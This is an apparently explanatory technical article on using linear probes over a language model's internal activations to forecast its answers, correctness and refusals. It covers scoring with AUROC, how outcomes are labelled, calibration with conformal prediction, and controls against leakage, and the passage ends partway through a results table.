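# Predicting a language model's answers, correctness and refusals from its internal activations

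## What a model computes before it answers, and what can be forecast from it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To get these probabilities, it first computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which carry information about more than the next word. Researchers have long trained small classifiers, known as probes, on activations to find out what a network represents. Before the model writes anything, a probe can also forecast which answer the model will give, whether that answer will be right, and whether the model will decline to answer. The accuracy of these forecasts varies a lot with the model, the task and the kind of outcome.

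### From the prompt to the first token

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin".

The text first goes through a tokenizer, which cuts it into tokens: words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a part known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes information at a single position. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer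 Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, since later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives the step in one line:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + g(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)})$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $j$, called the hidden state or activation, and $g$ is the layer's attention and MLP together. A typical model with about 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so it computes 320 hidden states for a ten-token prompt, or about 1.3 million numbers.

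Because the arguments of $g$ stop at $i$, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, so most predictors read the hidden state there. In a chat system, this last prompt token is rarely a word the user typed, because the software wraps the message in a template that ends by opening the assistant's turn. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists the endings for several model families. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, the template also includes the marker that opens the reasoning.

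By the last token of the Dallas prompt, a good deal has happened. Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from components that respond to Dallas, through components that stand for Texas, to others that promote the word "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group and switched on the group for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So a fact that appears nowhere in the text was present in the activations and shaped the answer. (A more direct association between Dallas and Austin was at work too, and the tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

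After the final layer, an unembedding matrix turns the last token's hidden state into one score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities stay as they are, and lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens. If "Austin" had a probability of 0.8 and "Houston" 0.2 at $T = 1$, then "Austin" would rise to 0.94 at $T = 0.5$. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

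The choice between greedy decoding and sampling limits what anyone can forecast. Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the model's weights determine the whole output, so a perfect forecast is possible in principle. Under sampling, the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a forecast from the prompt's hidden states can at best give the probability of each outcome. Many studies therefore forecast a success rate, the share of repeated samples that are correct. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) makes a related distinction between properties of the current run and the distribution over future runs.

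Each token a model chooses also constrains the rest. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". "Smallest" is a plausible word after "Pluto is the" because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true sentences start that way. GPT-4 (March 2023 version) went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, though it is one of the largest.

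Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, puts more text between the prompt and the answer. In an example from *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025), the prompt asks whether osteoclasts (A) deposit bone or (B) resorb it. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, first writes that osteoclasts are cells that break down bone tissue and are responsible for reabsorption, adds a sentence on where they come from, and then answers B. A reader could guess B from the word "reabsorption". Ashok and May wanted to know whether B could be predicted earlier, from the hidden state at the prompt's last colon, before the model had written a word. Models trained to reason at length can write thousands of tokens between that position and the answer.

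### Predictors and their targets

A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. It is a white-box predictor because it uses the model's weights or hidden states, whereas black-box predictors use only prompts, outputs and past results. An assessor is a black-box predictor, a separate model trained to forecast from the prompt alone whether a given language model will succeed.

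Any of these can aim at three different targets, illustrated by another prompt from Lindsey and colleagues: "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." The first target is the answer, meaning the word the model outputs, such as "tennis" or "chess". The second is correctness, meaning whether Batkin does play that sport. The third is refusal, taken broadly to mean whether the model declines to name a sport. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined, apologising that it could find no definite record of such a person. When the researchers removed the chat format and had the same model continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Someone could have forecast that word without knowing whether it was correct.

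A model that can use software tools may answer with an action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, use a reasoning model's hidden state just before the first reasoning token to forecast whether the model will call a tool.

Researchers can label an answer or a refusal from the model's output alone, but to label correctness they also need an outside source of truth. Ashok and May encountered this difference when their probes, which could forecast several kinds of behaviour, failed to predict which multiple-choice questions the model would get wrong. They attributed the failure to the model's lack of the necessary knowledge.

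Refusal in the broad sense includes both abstention and refusal proper. A model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, as with the Batkin question. Refusal proper is a matter of policy, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku turned down a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which together give off a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind abstention. A group of components that promote "can't answer" is active by default in chats, and components for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress it. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" components for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. This mechanism can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, and some of the "known" components were weakly active. Familiarity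 with his name was apparently enough to stop the model from abstaining, but not enough for it to answer correctly.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

Suppose a probe estimates the chance that a model will answer each of four questions correctly, and its scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The model then gets the first and third right and the other two wrong. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Here 0.9 is higher than both 0.7 and 0.2, while 0.6 is higher than 0.2 but lower than 0.7, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

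Accuracy also requires a cut-off and depends on which one is chosen. If the probe forecasts "right" for every score above 0.5, it is correct on three of the four questions. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 reduces that to two.

A worse problem is that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. A predictor that always forecasts success is 95% accurate but catches none of the 50 failures. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every question the same score. A second predictor that flags 40 of the 50 failures and raises 60 false alarms is 93% accurate, but it is the only useful one of the two.

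This happens with strong models on familiar tests. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems, taking the most common of five answers as the model's answer to each problem. At its highest reasoning setting, the model got 92% of the problems right, so always predicting success would have been 92% accurate. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64.

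AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether a score of 80% goes with success 80% of the time. Dividing all four scores in the example by ten would leave AUROC at 0.75, although the probe would then give the model only a 9% chance on the question with the highest score. AUROC can also make a predictor look better than it is when the cases of interest are rare. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for such datasets because it better reflects performance on the rarer class.

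### The work of 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models estimate two probabilities. For P(True), a model first wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was true. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model estimated from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and trained P(IK) to predict the share that were correct. They read P(IK) from an extra output attached to the model, at the last token of the question. With their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, training only on trivia gave an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a story-completion test. Adding story completion, arithmetic and programming to the training raised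 the story-completion figure to 0.853. P(IK) also changed with the content of the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

P(IK) is a forecast in the full sense, but it isn't a probe, because the researchers retrained the entire model along with the new output. The retraining may have created some of the information that the forecasts use. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to make such forecasts, but leaves open how much of that information a model's hidden states contain without this retraining.

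Azaria and Mitchell ran 6,084 short true or false statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", through OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B without changing either model. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states to classify the statements as true or false, and always tested it on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, its accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with about 50% for guessing. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The cut-off was partly responsible, since the classifier labelled about 70% of these sentences true. When they fitted the cut-off to some of the sentences, the best layer reached 71% on the rest.

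The classifier read all of these statements after they were complete, so it was checking them rather than forecasting. Checking has an advantage over forecasting because the classifier can use the words the model chose. In the Pluto example, the mistake became likely only with the word "smallest", which isn't available to a classifier that reads only the prompt.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tokens beyond the next one can be predicted from a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New", and the test is whether "York" can also be recovered from the hidden state at "in". The best method recovered the second token more than 48% of the time, against 20.1% for a baseline that used only which words tend to follow which. The test covered only places where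 the model's next token was correct, which probably inflates the figure. The method transplanted the hidden state into another run of the model, behind a specially trained prompt, so the model's own later layers contributed to the prediction. Plain linear readouts beat the baseline by much less.

Later work suggests that hidden states carry information about tokens further ahead in some tasks than in others. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes from before the output shared with later ones. When the task required looking ahead, as in finding a path, the early codes carried information about tokens well beyond the next one, but in tasks governed by local grammar it was mostly about the next token. The paper also repeats an older warning that a probe can pick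 up information the model never uses. This matters less for forecasting than for explaining a model, because forecasting requires only a signal that correlates with the outcome.

Ashok and May combined Azaria and Mitchell's approach of leaving the model unchanged with the forecasting done by Kadavath and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of the input tokens alone, whereas probing studies had commonly used the generated tokens as well. On eight multiple-choice datasets, they read the 18th of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers at the last prompt token. The classifiers predicted the answer the model would reach after its chain of thought better than chance on every dataset, though the margins varied widely.

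## Building a predictor: labels, probe and calibration

To build a probe like the ones Ashok and May used, researchers need a model whose hidden states they can read, a set of prompts and a record of what the model did with each one. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough. The researchers fit a classifier on part of the data, choose its settings on another part and measure its accuracy on the rest. Choices at each step can change the measured accuracy, starting with what counts as success.

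### Defining the outcome

Suppose a model answers the same question $K$ times. Let $c_k$ be 1 if the $k$-th answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lugoloobi and colleagues use four definitions of success:

- Greedy success: the one answer that greedy decoding produces is correct.
- Success rate: the probability $s$ that a sampled answer is correct, which researchers estimate as $\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k$.
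- Majority vote, or Maj@K: the most frequent of the $K$ answers is correct.
- Pass@K: at least one of the $K$ answers is correct, which for independent samples has probability $1-(1-s)^K$.

The same question can look easy under one definition and hard under another. If $s$ is 0.3, the model has an 83% chance of at least one correct answer in five. The chance that the correct answer wins a majority vote depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If they are all the same, the correct answer needs three votes out of five, which happens 16% of the time. If they all differ, two votes are enough, and the chance rises to 47%.

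Labels are noisier when they are based on fewer samples. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from their smaller models but only five from GPT-OSS-20B, because of the compute required. The standard error of $\hat{s}$ is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/K}$, so for a true success rate of 0.3 it is about 0.06 with 50 samples and 0.20 with five. With five samples, there is a 17% chance that all the answers to such a question would be wrong, making the question look impossible for the model.

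The answers also need grading. Unit tests can check code and a known final number can check a mathematics answer, but free text usually needs a human or AI judge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) had the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers to 784 factual questions as correct, wrong or a refusal. A second AI grader with web search mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but was stricter.

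Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5. For a dataset with equally many right and wrong answers, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives an average shift of

$$\frac{e}{N}\,|2A-1|$$

where $e$ of the $N$ labels are wrong and $A$ is the true AUROC. With 50 wrong labels in 1,000, a true AUROC of 0.80 would come out at about 0.77. Errors that correlate with the predictor's scores, a case that *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) analyses, are worse because they can also push the figure up. For example, a grader that favours long answers will flatter any predictor that tracks length.

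### The ceiling that sampling sets

Randomness in sampling limits the accuracy of even a perfect predictor. Suppose half the questions in a test have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Given these exact rates, the best a predictor can do is forecast "right" for the easier half and "wrong" for the harder half. On average, it will be correct on 90% of the easier questions and 70% of the harder ones, or 80% overall.

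The AUROC can be worked out from 100 answers, 50 to each kind of question. On average, the model gets 45 of the easier ones right and 5 wrong, and 15 of the harder ones right and 35 wrong. Pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, the right answer is to an easier question and the wrong one is to a harder question, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 15 × 5 = 75 pairs, it ranks them the wrong way round. The other 750 pairs are ties, because both questions have the same success rate, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125.

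In general, the highest possible accuracy is the average of $\max(s, 1-s)$ over the questions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists the corresponding loss, the average of $1-\max(s,1-s)$, among the errors that remain when a classifier may decline to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* that no function of the problem alone can achieve a higher AUROC than ranking by the true success rate.

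The ceiling changes with the definition of success, even when the questions and the model stay the same:

| Outcome to forecast | Chance of success, easier half | Chance of success, harder half | Best accuracy | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.81 |
| Majority vote of five (wrong answers all the same) | 99% | 16% | 91% | 0.92 |
| At least one success in five | almost 100% | 83% | 92% | 0.77 |
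| Greedy answer | fixed for each question | fixed for each question | 100% | 1 |

Pass@5 has a higher accuracy ceiling than a single sample but a lower AUROC ceiling. The 92% accuracy isn't impressive, since a predictor that always forecasts success would also reach it. On these questions, an AUROC of 0.77 would be the highest achievable for Pass@5 but well below the maximum for the majority vote.

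In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) estimated this ceiling for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They scored each run on tau2-bench, a test of tool use, by how often the agent had failed the same task. The median AUROC across 18 combinations of agent and domain was 0.954 when that failure rate included the run being scored and 0.855 when it included only the other runs. The true ceiling is probably between these values, because the first method lets each run help predict itself and the second uses only about three other runs.

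The same paper shows what such a figure leaves out. An agent attempted two tasks from the Django software project ten times each and solved one of them nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only these rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task, because every attempt at a task gets the same score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split the overall figure accordingly:

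$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which the same model attempted the same task in both runs. In their data $w$ was below 0.07%, so the overall AUROC almost entirely measured how well a predictor could tell harder cases from easier ones. A pre-generation probe can only make that distinction, because the prompt's hidden state is the same on every run. The probe can therefore help decide whether to give the model a question, but it can't help choose between two of the model's answers.

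### Layer and token position

Researchers also have to choose which of the prompt's hidden states to read. Ashok and May trained probes at each position of multiple-choice questions from CosmoQA, a reading test. Accuracy was close to chance in the first quarter of the question, then rose steadily and jumped at the final tokens.

A chat template adds tokens after the user's message, and any of them can serve as the final position. Lugoloobi and colleagues find these tokens by applying the template to a placeholder message and taking whatever follows it. They fit a probe at each of these tokens in every layer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best position on three of four datasets was the fifth token from the end, where the template closes the user's turn. For GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting, the best position was always the last token.

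Probes on early layers do poorly, but there is no general rule for choosing among the other layers. Ashok and May found that the choice between middle and late layers depended on the dataset. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's probes for correctness worked best in the middle of the network, while those separating refusals from wrong answers worked best at the last layer. Within the right region, the exact layer may not matter much. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) compared the last eight of 36 layers in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and their cross-validated AUROCs differed by only 0.005.

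### Fitting the probe

The chosen hidden state $h$ is a vector of $D$ numbers. Researchers usually standardise each number first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that numbers on a large scale don't dominate.

The simplest probe takes the average hidden state of the questions the model got right, $\mu_1$, and of those it got wrong, $\mu_0$. It scores a new question by its position along the line between them:

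$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot h$$

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. With $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i + b)}}$$

The last term of the sum is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. It matters because $D$ is often larger than the number of questions. One of Lugoloobi and colleagues' training sets has 640 questions, and with 4,096 numbers for each, a linear probe without a penalty could fit nearly any labels perfectly, including random ones. Another remedy is to compress the hidden states first. Kazei reduces 2,048 numbers to 16 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

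When the target is a success rate, ridge regression fits the rate directly by minimising

$$\sum_i (\hat{s}_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

For a target with several classes, such as which of four options the model will choose, logistic regression uses a separate set of weights to score each class and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

The fourth option is a small neural network, with a layer of hidden units between the hidden state and the output:

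$$p = \sigma\big(v \cdot \max(0, Wh + a) + b\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the function that logistic regression also uses. Lugoloobi and colleagues use 256 hidden units. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this means about a million weights, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe.

An example with two numbers per hidden state, left unstandardised for simplicity, shows how these methods differ. A model gets questions A and B right and questions C and D wrong:

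| Question | Hidden state | Outcome | First number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | right | 3 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | right | 1 | 1 |
| C | (2, 2) | wrong | 2 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0) | wrong | 0 | 0 |

The class averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so their difference is (1, 0), and the difference-of-means probe uses only the first number. It ranks C above B and has an AUROC of 0.75. Subtracting the second number from the first separates the classes perfectly. The second number looks useless by itself because its average is the same in both classes, but it rises and falls with the first. Subtracting it therefore removes variation unrelated to correctness.

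Ridge regression can find this. Suppose the success rate is 0.9 for A and B and 0.3 for C and D. With no penalty, the fitted formula is $\hat{s} = 0.3 + 0.6(h_1 - h_2)$, which is exact for all four questions. With a penalty, the weights point along $(1, -\tfrac{4}{4+\lambda})$. The ranking stays perfect while $\lambda$ is below 4, but above 4 the probe ranks C ahead of B again. Under a very heavy penalty, ridge and logistic regression both approach the difference of means. A larger penalty therefore makes the probe rely less on correlations between the numbers, which are hard to estimate from a few hundred questions.

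For larger samples there is a formula. If both classes follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $d$, then according to *HalluTracer* (2026) the AUROC of a direction $w$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot d}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}d$. If both numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first differs between the classes, by 1, the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.76 and the best direction 0.88. The two directions can be far apart in real models too. When Kazei compared refusals with wrong answers in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the angle between the difference of means and the fitted probe was 63 degrees.

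A neural network helps only if no linear score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model answered correctly when two activations $(h_1, h_2)$ were (0, 0) or (1, 1), and incorrectly when they were (1, 0) or (0, 1). No weighted sum of the two activations would separate these cases. A network with two hidden units, $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$ and $\max(0, h_2 - h_1)$, could separate them, because the units add up to 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a neural network had little or no benefit for predicting greedy and majority-vote success.

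### Splitting the data and choosing settings

Researchers have to split the training and test data by question. If they sample ten answers to a question and assign them at random, some will end up in the training data and others in the test data, all with the same hidden state because they share a prompt. A probe that memorised the training questions could then look up each test question's success rate. In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, it could approach an AUROC of 0.81 without being able to predict anything about a new question. Hidden states from later in an answer differ but are still related. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question because the states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

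A probe's layer, token position and penalty strength need to be chosen on data separate from the training and test sets. A model with 28 layers and five template tokens, combined with the eight penalty strengths that Lugoloobi and colleagues try, gives 1,120 candidate probes, and the best score among so many will be partly luck. They choose the best probe on a validation set, a fifth of the original training data, and run only that probe on the test set, once. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chosen probe's AUROC was 0.921 on the validation set and 0.629 on the test set.

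Small test sets add to the problem. On AIME competition problems, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning fell from 0.761 to 0.286, well below guessing. The test had only 30 problems, and the model solves about 96% of such problems, so the 0.286 probably depends on one or two failures and means very little.

When there are few questions, nested cross-validation uses the data better than a single split. Di Cicco randomly split 444 programming tasks 50 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each time, Di Cicco split the training part again to choose the layer and the penalty, then refitted the probe on the whole training part and scored it once on the test part. The standardisation and compression used only training data, because even a mean computed over all tasks contains information about the test tasks. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits and other layers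 in the rest, so the average AUROC describes the whole procedure rather than one probe.

Kazei reports the best of 29 layers, chosen on the same folds used to measure accuracy. It acknowledges that this slightly favours the probe even when there is no signal, and advises against reading much into margins of one or two percentage points.

### Calibration and deferral

A probe's score is enough for ranking questions, but someone who wants to act on a forecast needs a probability. Platt scaling, which Lugoloobi and colleagues use, takes the probe's raw score $z$ and fits two numbers on validation data:

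$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

If the probe is overconfident, $a$ is below 1. For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a raw score of 2 becomes a probability of 73% instead of the uncorrected 88%. The AUROC stays the same for any positive $a$.

A user may also want the predictor to defer when its confidence is low, and let the model run or a person decide. If the predictor's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the user could set the confidence threshold to the accuracy they want. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proves that a calibrated predictor that defers whenever its confidence is below 90% will be right at least 90% of the time on the remaining cases. Real probabilities are never perfectly calibrated, but conformal prediction can still provide a guarantee.

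Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard recipe. Set aside $n$ labelled questions that played no part in training. For each one, compute one minus the probability that the probe gave to the outcome that in fact occurred, so that a high score marks a bad forecast. Let $\hat{q}$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these scores, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept. For a new question, keep every outcome that would score no higher than $\hat{q}$:

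$$C(h) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(h) \le \hat{q}\,\}, \qquad P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(h_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that all orderings of the 100 questions are equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the probe is useless, but most of its sets will then contain both outcomes.

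The predictor commits when the set contains exactly one outcome and defers otherwise. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.3, an outcome needs a probability of at least 70% to enter the set, so the predictor commits when one outcome reaches 70%, and otherwise the set is empty. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.8, any outcome with a probability of at least 20% enters the set, so the predictor commits only when one outcome has more than 80%.

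This guarantee covers all questions, including those on which the predictor defers. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) correctly states that, for automatic labelling, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs get a wrong automatic label. When the sets can't contain more than one outcome, deferrals also count against the limit, because the predictor defers by giving an empty set, which never contains the truth. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) points out that the criterion then adds the probability of an error to that of deferring. The error rate among the committed forecasts can be higher than $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a predictor commits on 20% of questions, gets half of those wrong and has both outcomes in the set for the rest. Then 10% of all questions get a wrong forecast, so the guarantee holds even though the forecasts are no more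 accurate than a coin toss.

Ashok and May describe the conformal recipe and present its guarantee as applying to the forecasts the probe commits to, but they use a different rule. They choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the committed forecasts on the validation data are correct, and if no threshold qualifies, the probe always defers. This rule targets the accuracy that matters to a user, but it has no guarantee because it doesn't account for small samples. If only ten validation cases pass a threshold and nine are correct, the threshold qualifies, yet a predictor with a true accuracy of 70% would do at least that well 15% of the time.

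*Learn then Test* (2021) adds an allowance for sampling error. For each threshold, it uses the exact binomial distribution to calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were above the limit, and keeps the threshold only if that probability is low. To show at the 10% level that accuracy among committed forecasts is at least 90%, a single threshold needs 22 committed cases without an error, or more if there are some errors. Trying many thresholds requires a further correction. The guarantee is probabilistic, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a bad threshold. Accuracy also doesn't always improve as the threshold rises, because the cases that drop out may be ones the predictor had right. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives guarantees for this situation.

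Repeated samples of one question aren't exchangeable with samples of new questions, so Wang and colleagues use one query per problem in each calibration group. They also use separate data to adjust the probabilities and to set the threshold. A change in the mix of questions also breaks exchangeability. When Wang and colleagues moved their predictor to other datasets, models or reasoning steps, its sets contained the truth at a rate within five percentage points of the 90% target in all 32 settings, but this wasn't guaranteed.

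Even without any change, the average can hide poor results for some groups. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* reports that using one threshold for all languages gives too few correct sets for hard languages and more than necessary for easy ones. Separate thresholds fix this but require labelled examples for each language. The same approach would work for different subjects or kinds of task.

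### Controls and common faults

A probe can reach a high AUROC by picking up only obvious properties of the prompt. Long problems tend to be hard, and words such as "prove" or "2025" may be enough to predict that the model will fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore fit two text baselines, one using only the number of words and the other using word counts weighted toward rare words (TF-IDF). Kazei uses four baselines, the strongest of which also includes the question's subject area and expected difficulty, and credits the hidden state only with its improvement over the best of the four.

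Another control removes a property from the hidden states. Di Cicco fits each number $h_j$ as a linear function of the prompt's length $L$ on the training data and keeps what is left over:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (\hat{a}_j + \hat{b}_j L)$$

A probe trained on $\tilde{h}$ can no longer use the linear effect of length, and in Di Cicco's case its AUROC fell by only 0.04. A nonlinear effect of length can survive the subtraction, although nonlinear models given only the length did no better than a linear one here. If long problems really are harder for the model, the subtraction also removes part of a genuine signal.

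Researchers can test the procedure by randomly shuffling the labels among the questions and repeating every step. The AUROC should then be near 0.5, and a clearly higher figure suggests a leak. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replace the hidden states with random noise, which should give an AUROC of 0.5, and with a feature that encodes the outcome, which should give a nearly perfect AUROC. However, shuffling won't reveal faults in the labels themselves.

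A token limit can distort correctness labels. If the model runs out of tokens before it answers and the grader marks the answer wrong, the probe learns partly to predict long answers. The effect can be large. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found several such faults in earlier versions of the same work, including a limit of 224 tokens on school mathematics problems. With that limit, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. At 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could parse were correct. Limits vary widely between studies. Di Cicco allowed 1,024 tokens for each program, so some of the failures may be unfinished code. Lugoloobi and colleagues allowed 3,000 for the Qwen mathematics models and 131,072 for GPT-OSS-20B.

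When a probe reads part of the output, the choice of where to stop reading can also leak the label. Suppose researchers cut each answer at the first appearance of the correct number, to keep the probe from seeing it. Answers that contain the number end early and the others run on, so the length of the text reveals the label. Stopping halfway through each run has a similar effect, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out, because the halfway point isn't known until the run ends. They stop after a fixed number of turns instead. A pre-generation probe avoids this problem because it always stops at the end of the prompt.

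Questions from the model's own training data can also distort the labels. Wang and colleagues studied a small model, based on GPT-2, that correctly answered 82% of the problems it had seen in training and 42% of new ones. A probe trained on both could do well by recognising familiar problems, which wouldn't help when every question is new. To control for this, Lugoloobi and colleagues split their programming problems by each model's release date.

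## Forecasting whether the answer will be correct

### Factual questions

When a model answers a short factual question, hardly any text comes between the last hidden state of the prompt and the outcome. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) put such questions to six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their largest set had 60,000 general questions from TriviaQA. Three narrower sets covered the countries cities are in, the birth years of notable people and the countries that won Olympic events. Two mathematical sets contained simple arithmetic and the school problems of GSM8K. The models saw three example questions with answers and then answered by greedy decoding.

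The researchers used a difference-of-means probe at the end of the question. They chose each model's layer on 10,000 trivia questions, fitted the direction to other trivia questions and applied it unchanged to all six sets. This gave the following AUROCs:

| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
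| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
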